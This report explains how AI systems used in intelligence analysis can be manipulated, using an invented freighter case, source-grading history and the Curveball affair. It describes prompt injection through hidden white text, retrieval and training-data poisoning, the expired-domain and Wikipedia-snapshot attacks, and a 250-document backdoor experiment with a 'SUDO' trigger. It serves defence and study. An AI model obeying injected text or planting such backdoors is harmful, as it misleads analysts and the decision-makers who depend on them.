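# Protecting AI-assisted intelligence analysis from manipulated sources

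## What AI does in intelligence work and where an adversary can interfere

Intelligence analysis turns information about foreign governments, armed groups and other matters of national concern into judgments for decision-makers. Intelligence services now use AI for a growing share of this work, including sorting, translating, searching and summarising what they collect, and have begun to use it to draft reports. Much of the material comes from sources an adversary can manipulate, such as websites, social media, radio signals and ship decks photographed by satellite. Someone who knows that an AI system will process a document can write it to manipulate the system's output. Protecting AI-assisted analysis from this is partly a computer security problem and partly an old intelligence problem, since services have always worked from sources that might be lying.

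### Sources and stages

Ministers and military planners cannot observe another government's deliberations or an enemy's missiles in person. In *AI and expertise*, an essay the CIA published under a pen name, Martin therefore describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret for them.

The service has four main kinds of source. Human intelligence comes from people whom case officers recruit for their access to secrets. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions, and imagery comes from satellites, aircraft and drones. Open-source intelligence draws on publicly or commercially available information, including news, social media, company registers and commercial satellite images. In this report, "source" means any origin of information that goes into an assessment, whether a person,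 an intercepted signal, an image, a document, a dataset or a website.

Collection gathers the material, and processing makes it usable, for instance by translating a broadcast or transcribing a phone call. In analysis, somebody weighs the material and reaches a judgment, and reporting delivers that judgment to the person who needs it. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, divides open-source work into more stages, including a separate one for verification, the check of a claim against other sources. Verification is the main defense against deception, but it depends on the sources being independent, meaning that an error in one source, or an adversary's control of it, does not make error or control more likely in another.

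### What the services use AI for

The CIA's Osiris tool is the best-known example in open-source work. Ewbank (2024), who had recently left the agency as deputy director for digital innovation, described it in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. AI tools triage, translate and transcribe incoming material. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse text, then summarises it, and a chatbot takes the user's follow-up questions. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris. Ewbank added that it helped specialists get through a mass of material but did not produce analytic products.

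Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time the year before, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no human was involved. Ellis also announced AI "coworkers", which the agency plans to build into all its analytic platforms within two years. These tools are meant to flag trends, edit drafts, compare them with the agency's standards and help draft key judgments. Ellis promised that they would not do the analysts' thinking, but drafting key judgments, which busy readers look at first, is more than clerical work. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

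Other agencies are heading the same way. A senior adviser at the Defense Intelligence Agency wants AI to sift tens of millions of pieces of data and wants to automate the release of the resulting reports (Edwards, 2026, *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions*). The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has been frank about accepting risk to move faster: "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

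The Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US Defense Department, works on a larger scale. It brings together intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps. One regional command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box, and human analysts remain responsible for validating the label. Language models let users ask questions about uploaded documents and can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. By March 2026 every US combatant command had the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A Pentagon official told a conference that the system had about 50,000 users in January and more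 than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that, according to defense officials, Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. A person who read a page every two minutes for eight hours would finish 240 pages, so it would take 25,000 people to check the system by rereading all its input. The pace of operations also leaves little time for checking. According to Harper's account, US forces struck 13,000 targets with Maven's help in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

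Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI decision-support systems too. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that because these systems rely on large amounts of data, corrupting that data could become a military strategy.

### How the systems work

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. A training program feeds it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole body of text, where xₜ is the token at position t. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, many of them from the web, and then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers.

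The first and longest part of this procedure trains the model to predict what text comes next, whether or not the text is true. The weights don't record which documents shaped a given answer, so a planted falsehood is hard to find afterwards. The intelligence services also do not control most of this training. The CIA's technology chief told Fortune that Osiris runs on models from several commercial providers, which he would not name, and CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude has powered Maven's language functions.

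A model's weights contain no information about events after its training, such as a ship that sailed last week. Retrieval-augmented generation supplies this information by searching for documents and giving them to the model to answer from. In a common design, software splits the document collection into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the question in the same way, picks the handful of passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, and adds them to the model's input next to the question. The model can cite these passages in its answer. This search finds passages on the subject of the question but doesn't check whether they are true.

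A research agent is an AI system that plans its own searches, reads the results and writes a report. Palmieri and colleagues describe the usual loop, in which the model writes out a step of reasoning, calls a tool such as a search engine or a database, receives the result and reasons again, until it has met its objective or reached a stopping rule. Since each result shapes the next search, a false page that turns up early can distort all the agent's later searches.

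### One question, followed through the system

In this invented example, an analyst asks a research agent what the freighter *Corvina* is carrying. The agent looks up the ship's owner and last port. It finds a port notice, an article in the shipping press, a record of the positions the ship broadcast by radio, a satellite picture on which a vision model has labelled the deck cargo, and a translation of an intercepted call to the port agent. It cites these five sources and reports that the *Corvina* is probably carrying irrigation pumps, but the hold is full of missile parts.

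The deception could have begun years earlier, in the training data. Data poisoning means planting false or crafted material in the data that an AI system learns from or retrieves. The ship's owner might have filled the web with pages that describe the line as a carrier of farm machinery, so that a model trained on them would lean towards pumps before it had searched for anything. A more elaborate version is a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Here the trigger might be the name of the line, and tests that did not include the name would not reveal the backdoor. Experimenters have planted both kinds in working models. The drawback for the attacker is that the material has to get into somebody else's training set long before anyone asks about the *Corvina*.

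An adversary can get quicker results by planting documents for the model to retrieve. A forged article that repeats the wording of the likely question ("*Corvina* cargo manifest irrigation pumps") will rank high in the search, and the model will treat it as evidence. If four more websites copy the article, the model may count five confirmations. This is circular reporting, in which one claim reaches the analyst by several routes and appears to be several independent claims. The attack succeeds only if the forgery is in the collection, the search retrieves it, and it outweighs the honest documents retrieved with it. A defender can try to prevent any of these.

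The port notice could be entirely accurate and still do harm if it contained hidden text. For example, a sentence below its last line, in white type on a white page, could tell any AI system to leave sanctions records out of its report. A language model receives its user's request and the documents as one stream of text and may fail to keep them apart. Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model obeys as if it were an instruction from its user. Unlike a forgery, an injected instruction doesn't have to be plausible, because it changes what the agent does with the evidence. The resulting report may contain no false statement that a fact-checker could find.

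An adversary can also manipulate images and signals. The crew could stack crates of real pumps on deck for the satellite to photograph, broadcast a false position, post a doctored photo of the hold on social media, or talk about pumps on a telephone line they know is tapped. None of this requires access to the service's computers, and a trick that fools the sensor can fool a human interpreter as readily as a vision model.

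At the end of this process, the analyst receives a fluent paragraph with five citations, each to a real document. Intelligence services have formal procedures for grading sources, but the analyst can apply them only to what the report includes.

### Mistakes, lies and break-ins

Models also make mistakes without an adversary's interference. They hallucinate, producing plausible but unfounded statements. The CIA's technology chief told Fortune that models are best treated like a "crazy, drunk friend". *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts may give too much weight to their authoritative tone.

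Manipulation should be treated differently from ordinary model errors, which serve nobody's purpose in particular. Some ordinary errors vary from run to run, so asking twice, or asking a second model, catches a share of them. A planted falsehood pushes the answer in the same direction each time, and two models that read the same forged article will agree about it. A manipulated claim can also come with an accurate citation to a false document, while a hallucinated claim often has no real document to support it. Retrieval reduces hallucination by tying the model to its documents, but it gives more influence to whoever writes them, a tension that Palmieri and colleagues also point out.

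An attacker who breaks into a system could in principle alter stored documents, change how the search ranks them, or replace the model, none of which an attacker who only publishes material can do. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, confirmed that in November 2026 hackers got into an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use for open-source intelligence. ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA's Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) summarises the known damage as a disruption and some exposed unclassified information, with classified networks untouched. It mentions no altered data, so the case shows that intruders can reach such a system, but not whether anyone has used one to plant a conclusion.

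An adversary can put forged pages on a website and wait for collection software to gather them. Access controls, encryption and logs, the usual defences against intruders, do not stop this because the adversary never breaks into the system and the forged pages arrive by the same route as genuine ones. Defenders have to judge the content and origin of the material, which is much harder to automate.

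### Three measures of robustness

Claims that a system is "robust" mean little without figures, and a single figure can mislead. Three measures together make defences comparable.

How serious a threat an attack poses depends partly on what the attacker must control. An attack that needs a single web page is a bigger worry than one that needs a tenth of the document collection, and one that needs write access to the service's database is a different kind of problem. The threat also depends on what the attacker knows. A defence may stop a standard attack but fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

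Another measure is the false-conclusion rate, the share of finished answers or reports that endorse the planted falsehood. Because it describes the end product, it is stricter than a count of the forgeries that the search retrieved or a filter missed. A forged page that the model reads and rightly dismisses does not raise the rate. Testers should also measure the rate without an attack, since a model may reach the same false conclusion on its own.

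The remaining measure covers the drawbacks of a defence, which are abstentions, delay and lost true reports. A system abstains when it declines to answer and passes the case to a person. In an invented test of 200 questions, each with a planted falsehood, a system without a defence answers all 200 and endorses the falsehood in 60, a rate of 30%. With a defence, it abstains on 80 and endorses the falsehood in 6 of the 120 it answers, a rate of 5%. However, the undefended system had answered 50 of those 80 correctly. A low endorsement rate is therefore not enough to show that a defence is useful, since a system that abstained on every question would never endorse a falsehood.

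Delay matters because the *Corvina* will dock whether or not an analyst has cleared the backlog. Losing true reports is perhaps the most serious harm in intelligence. A rule that discards any claim found in only one place would remove the forged article, but also the account of the one dockworker who saw the crates opened.

### What researchers have tested so far

Published research on AI in open-source intelligence falls short of those needs. A review by Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested agents only under benign conditions, with input they assumed to be genuine. The review divides the field into nine areas of application, from collection to forensic support, and the studies did not address adversarial robustness in any of them. Fourteen studies dealt mainly with collection and twelve with analysis, but only six with verification and four with human review. Several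 authors proposed that a person check an agent's work at set points, but none of the agent studies tested whether that person would catch anything.

Hallucination is named as a concern in more than twenty of the studies. One measured it end to end in Allam's open-source intelligence system, which combined Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, with a purpose-built document collection. In the system's finished output, 4% of claims were fabricated or unsupported. Its citation accuracy was 96%, and it failed to complete 11% of its tasks. The collection was private and curated, so nobody else can repeat the test, and the 4% figure can't be used to predict what would happen if an adversary had written some of the documents.

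Good exam results are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do. In one study that the review covers, GPT-4o scored 91% on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, compared with an average of 72% for human experts. In another, based on threat analysts' real workflow, no model wrote acceptable reports on who was behind a complex attack. Newer models have long since overtaken those in both studies, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do in 2026, but the gap between the exam and workflow results is still a good reason for such testing.

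The assumption that input is honest seems especially doubtful for open sources. The review cites an analysis of 1.96 million tweets from 48 open-source intelligence communities, which found that about 9% of the tweets were misinformation, even without anyone trying to fool an AI system in particular. It also cites an experiment in which ten professional threat hunters accepted machine-written fake reports about as often as real ones. The sample was small, but the fakes came from GPT-2, a weak model by present standards.

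Several weaknesses limit what can be concluded from the review's omissions. Its 74 studies were picked by hand, and another team might have chosen differently. Only 37 form the core evidence, and 14 have nothing to do with open-source intelligence. The finding about agents rests on four studies, one of them by Palmieri, and at least one of the four reported no performance figures. Such a review would also miss classified testing and most of the attacks that security researchers have carried out on general-purpose retrieval systems and agents, which provide much of the usable evidence on manipulation.

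## How intelligence services grade sources and look for deception

Intelligence services guard against lying sources by grading incoming reports, running through checklists for deception, comparing rival explanations and telling readers how far to trust the evidence. An AI system that sorts or summarises reports either relies on these methods or replaces them. Researchers have tested only some of these methods, with mixed results.

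### The Admiralty code

The intelligence division of the British Admiralty developed the best-known grading system during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. Under the Admiralty code, an officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information. The letter depends mostly on the source's record, and the number on how likely the report is to be true.

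| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean "unknown" and are not the worst grades. Suppose a clerk in the *Corvina*'s last port has given a case officer mostly accurate information for four years, and now reports that soldiers guarded the ship while it loaded. The officer grades the report B2 because the clerk has a good record and his story fits other reporting but is unconfirmed. As pangearesearch's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* explains, an analyst who sees the grade knows this before reading the report.

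The value of a grade of 1 depends on how the information was confirmed. The US Army's version, reproduced in *Intelligence source and information reliability*, requires confirmation by independent sources. An older NATO standard required only that the information come from "another source" than the existing material. Four websites that copy one forged article could meet the NATO standard if it were read loosely, but not the Army's.

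The danger here is circular reporting, or counting one claim several times. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the CIA had three reports from a foreign service about an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger. In October 2002, US agencies obtained documents about the deal. The documents were forged, and the CIA later concluded that the reports had been based on them. Anyone who took the documents as confirmation of the reports was counting one forgery twice. The CIA withdrew the reports in April 2003, after the invasion.

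A patient adversary can exploit both the letter and the number. A double agent can earn a B for reliability by passing on true information until a lie becomes more useful. Under the older NATO standard, information gets a 5 for credibility if it contradicts earlier reporting or departs from the target's established pattern. False information that fits what the service already believes can therefore get a better credibility grade than true information that is surprising.

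The code also requires officers to judge the source and the information separately, which they seem to find hard. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that graders mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. When the number just follows the letter, it adds little information.

Readers of the grades are inconsistent too. In 1975 Samet gave US Army captains reports with different grades and asked which of two camps the enemy was more likely to attack. The captains then put a probability on each grade. A captain who had found an A3 report more convincing than a C1 should have given A3 the higher probability. In a third of cases, the two sets of answers conflicted or left the order unclear.

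A more recent Canadian-led experiment asked 74 Canadian and British analysts to rate grades from 0 to 100, without any report attached. Only 62% said they knew the scales. They gave better grades higher ratings on every measure, so the code conveys a rough order, but their ratings of extreme combinations conflicted. They thought an E1 report, from an unreliable source but confirmed, was more likely to be accurate than an A5 report, yet they rated the A5 report as more trustworthy. A second experiment, with 175 members of the public, produced a broadly similar pattern, which suggests that professional experience makes little difference to how people read the code.

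An earlier study of 57 analysts reported that they were less consistent when the letter and number conflicted. The finding did not hold when the researchers reanalysed the data with a different measure of error. Software could remove the inconsistency among readers by giving every B2 report the same weight, but it could not restore information the grader left out.

### Lies that fit expectations

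Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who devised several methods that analysts now learn, argued that deception works best when it reinforces what the target already believes. Barton Whaley, who catalogued twentieth-century military deceptions, had reached much the same view. In 1944, for example, the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to suggest a landing near Calais. German commanders already expected one there, and they held back forces to meet it even after the Allies landed in Normandy.

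People scrutinise evidence less when they expect it. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, a study by the US research organisation MITRE, found this in a task closer to real analysis than the usual laboratory puzzle. Participants' beliefs at the time they received a new piece of evidence significantly affected how they assessed it. A deceiver who knows an analyst's beliefs can therefore succeed with a fairly weak story.

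Analysts learn four checklists to counter this, each with an acronym:

- **Motive, opportunity and means (MOM):** does an adversary have a reason to deceive us, a channel through which to do it, and the ability to do it well?
- **Past opposition practices (POP):** has this adversary deceived others before, and how?
- **Manipulability of sources (MOSES):** could the adversary control or feed the source?
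- **Evaluation of evidence (EVE):** does the source's account hold together, and does other evidence support it?

The *Corvina*'s owner has an obvious motive and controls the deck, the radio and the press release. The third list is the most useful here because it draws attention to the dockworker and the port clerk, whom the owner may not control.

The lists have no rule for combining the answers. Hostile governments nearly always have a motive and usually some history of deception, so an analyst who follows the first two lists may suspect everything. Services adopted most such techniques because they looked sensible, without first testing them. Iraq's history of deception also shows that suspicion can help a liar if analysts suspect the wrong party.

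### Curveball

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They based this judgment largely on Iraq's supposed mobile production plants, and almost all the evidence for these plants came from an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Germany's intelligence service controlled him and refused the CIA direct access to him. It passed its debriefings to the human intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

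The officers who sent out those reports never tried to establish whether Curveball was reliable. They thought of themselves as a conduit, and considered a source validated if analysts believed the information. The analysts believed it because it was detailed, technically feasible and consistent with other material. The plausibility of the story therefore replaced any check on the man, a confusion the Admiralty code exists to prevent. Curveball should have been graded F on that scale. The October estimate instead called him "credible", which apparently referred only to the technical plausibility of his reports.

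Three other people seemed to back him up, with one report each. One, another asylum seeker, recanted in October 2003. A second had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group, and the Defense Intelligence Agency declared him a fabricator in May 2002. But the agency neither withdrew his report nor attached the warning to it, and by July analysts were using the report again. The third described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The estimate cited "multiple sensitive sources" for a claim that depended overwhelmingly on one. The effect on the reader was similar to that of circular reporting, although the sources were separate people.

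There was physical evidence against Curveball as well. By 2001 two foreign services had noticed that satellite images showed a wall across the route his mobile plants supposedly took in and out of one site. American analysts set this aside, speculating that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool anyone studying the images. In a memorandum, the CIA treated years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the plants were "well hidden". The analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons before 1991 and did not want to do so again. They suspected the Iraqi government of deception, but not their own source.

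Several people did suspect Curveball:

- In May 2000 an American official met him and noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said that he spoke none. The official's concerns did not reach CIA operations supervisors by email until 4 February 2003.
- In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, while officially continuing to support his reporting.
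- That autumn a representative of the German service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be inventing his story. The representative added that the service would deny this if asked. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that the agency had other sources.

In December the CIA held a meeting to settle the matter. The division's group chief argued that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to certain places, and that he could have got some of his knowledge from published material. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, accurate and confirmed by another source. The official who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst and played down the doubts in his written summary.

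The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, reports that the German service would not certify the information or release the original transcripts. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify it. When Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the mobile plants to the UN Security Council on 5 February, nobody had told him of the doubts. The division chief says he warned the CIA's director and deputy director in the days before the speech, but neither remembers it.

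After the invasion, investigators found no mobile weapons plants. They learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995. He had claimed to be present at an accident that killed 12 people in 1998, but travel records showed that he was abroad at the time. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and in May the agency withdrew his reports. It believed that he had lied to win asylum, and found no evidence that anyone had told him to lie. By then the error had affected analysis of other subjects. One CIA analyst said that much of the confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons had been "built on" the confidence about its biological ones.

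### Sourcing rules after Iraq

Congress responded with a 2004 law on standards of analysis, which led to a set of rules known as ICD 203 (McMahon, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, 2024). The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including "possible denial and deception", to separate information from assumptions and judgments, and to consider alternative explanations.

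The rules also separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and each term for it has a range. "Likely" means 55–80%, for example, and "almost certain" means 95–99%. Confidence is how strong the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. An analyst may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so a report on the *Corvina* might read: "The ship is probably carrying pumps. We have low confidence in this judgment because the owner could have staged most of the evidence." The second sentence is more useful to a reader worried about deception. Some psychologists object that likelihood and confidence are not fully separable, since a 99% probability leaves so little room for error that it makes little sense to have low confidence in it.

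ODNI's companion directive on citations, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, calls for a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source. The endnote should cite the most original source available, which helps prevent circular reporting. If the source may change or vanish, as a web page can, the agency must normally keep a record for at least a year, so that analysts can still examine a planted page after its author deletes it. A summary of the whole body of sources is "strongly encouraged" but not required. It would cover the sources' weaknesses, which of them matter most, and where they corroborate or contradict each other. Policymakers who read an honest summary in October 2002 would have learned that they were relying on one man whom no American had vetted.

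AI tools now have to fit into these rules. Federal News Network reported that a standard ODNI issued in December 2024 covers how officers cite AI-generated material. McMahon argues that a tool must link to the original documents, quote them exactly and separate facts from interpretation. If a surveillance team writes that a suspect drove through stop lights and went the wrong way up a one-way street, the tool should report those details, not just that the suspect drove "evasively". These practices would make a report easier to check but would not show whether a source document was forged.

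### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The 2004 law also made structured methods of analysis mandatory. One of the best known is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, which is supposed to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation too early. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each item fits each explanation, from +2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent). The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

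An analyst might fill in a table for the *Corvina* like this:

| Evidence | Pumps | Missile parts, no deception | Missile parts, planted evidence of pumps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trade press reports pumps | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Satellite image shows pump crates | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Tapped call mentions pumps | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Port clerk reports armed guard | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Dockworker reports missile parts | −2 | +2 | +2 |
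| **Total of negative ratings** | **−3** | **−3** | **0** |

Without the last column, the other explanations would be tied. Adding it changes how the analyst reads the first three items, because a competent deceiver would have produced the same evidence. This is a good reason to include "we are being deceived" as a separate explanation.

But the deception column is too hard to score against, because almost any evidence fits it, whether of pumps or of missile parts. American analysts reasoned this way when they took the failure to find Iraq's mobile plants as proof of how well Iraq had hidden them. For a fair comparison, analysts need to draw a prediction from the deception explanation that could turn out to be false. For example, if the pumps are a cover story, the supposed buyer should have no record of ordering them. If somebody outside the owner's control confirmed a genuine order, the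 deception column would get a −2.

Bayes' rule handles this better. It multiplies the starting odds of one explanation over another by how much more likely the evidence is under the first than under the second. Suppose the odds start at 19 to 1 in favour of pumps over a staged missile shipment. The satellite image is about equally likely in both cases, so the odds stay about the same. If the dockworker's report is 20 times more likely with missile parts on board, the odds shift to 20 to 19 in favour of missiles, a probability of about 51%. The table clearly favoured deception on the same kind of evidence because it ignored how unlikely a staged shipment was to begin with.

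Discarding positive ratings can also rank a barely supported explanation above a well-supported one. An explanation with four ratings of +2 and one of −2 ranks below an explanation with three zeros, a +1 and a −1. The table also counts each row as separate evidence. The *Corvina*'s owner could have arranged the article, the crates and the phone call, but the method doesn't prompt the analyst to treat them as the work of one person.

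Trials of the method have been discouraging. In the MITRE study, it reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) among non-analysts but had no effect on professional analysts.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, randomly assigned 50 British analysts either to learn and use analysis of competing hypotheses or to work however they liked. The analysts read about a detained man in an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe and which of them the man had, then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The researchers could measure the error exactly because the correct probabilities followed from these figures. The method did not improve accuracy, and the untrained group did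 slightly better. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its estimates were no more accurate.

Simple arithmetic helped much more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged the judgments of several analysts. Together, these steps reduced the average error by 61%.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, found that analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps, and found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias. This study also had 50 randomly assigned analysts and two of the same authors, and it probably reports the same experiment, so counting it as a second confirmation would be a mistake.

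Whitesmith separately tested the version of the method that British intelligence analysts learn. She found no significant reduction in confirmation bias or in the influence of the order in which evidence arrives. The trials were small and could have missed a modest benefit, and the analysts in the Mandel trial had averaged only 14 months in the job. Whitesmith points out, however, that many published studies of these biases had fewer than 50 participants, and that a small sample does not by itself make a study too weak to find an effect. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter of her book that pools earlier experiments, found no compelling evidence that these biases affect intelligence analysis differently from other analysis.

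Services therefore have better reason to average several separate judgments than to require analysts to fill in the table. The Admiralty code is still useful as a rough ranking if services pass on the reasons for each grade along with it. The sourcing rules and deception checklists have not been tested in a comparable trial, and the case for them rests mainly on failures such as Curveball.

The analysts in the tribe experiment worked from true information. Averaging their answers is the best-tested improvement, but it would not have corrected falsified figures.

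## Poisoned training data and tests for planted behaviour

Like the analysts in the tribe experiment, a language model can reason well from falsified information. An analyst who doubts a report can find out who wrote it, but can't trace what a model learned in training to a particular page. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that the clearest difference between data poisoning and ordinary propaganda is that the person misled may never see the planted material.

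### Distorted beliefs and backdoors

If planted pages make a model lean towards pumps, it will lean that way whoever asks. The effect is like a change to the starting odds in Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, the odds began at 19 to 1 in favour of pumps, and the dockworker's report raised the probability of missiles to about 51%. If planted pages had moved the starting odds to 99 to 1, the same report would have raised it to only 17%. Language models don't apply the rule explicitly, but a model with a strong initial lean can similarly give good evidence too little weight.

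A backdoor, by contrast, depends on its trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define it as a conditional rule. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T:

- p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T
- p(y | x) = p_normal(y | x) if it does not

A distorted belief is easier to expose than a backdoor, because it shows up whenever someone asks the model about the subject. But testers need to know the right answer already to recognise the distortion, and intelligence services mostly ask questions whose answers they don't know.

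### How planted text gets into a training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an outsider could tamper with training data. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture from the same address. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. On the day COYO-700M, a newer and larger list, came out in August 2022, some of its domains had already expired, and control of 0.1% of its images would have cost less than $1,000.

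The researchers bought some of these domains, served only error messages, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time.

Wikipedia had a different weakness. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many developers train language models on periodic snapshots of the site. Software made these by copying the English articles in a fixed order at a steady rate, starting on the 1st and 20th of each month, so an attacker could predict to the minute when it would copy a given article. An edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even after a volunteer reverted it on the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's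 text in this way.

Researchers looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study then adopted checks that reveal altered files, but three large datasets released afterwards lacked these checks.

Attackers can also poison training data through comment sections. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set. To get 250 documents in, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. The usual quality filters did little to stop the comments.

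Fine-tuning, the further training on chosen examples that follows a model's long first stage of training, needs far less data than that stage. Developers often buy these examples from outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that an adversary could infiltrate a contractor, though researchers have studied this less than web poisoning. An intelligence service could also poison a model by accident. If the US agencies had fine-tuned a model on their own archive in 2002, the training data would have included almost 100 reports from the fabricator Curveball.

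An attacker who publishes a finished model for others to download has the most control, because they choose all the training data and can test the backdoor before release.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in what was then the largest experiment of its kind.

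They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the association would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

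They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)) for a text of n tokens. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as unpredictable, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The researchers tried 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the results were as follows:

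| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the attack worked on it at least as well. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough for the attack to work on models of any size.

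The same pattern held when the trigger instead made a model switch from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, where the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the backdoor worked.

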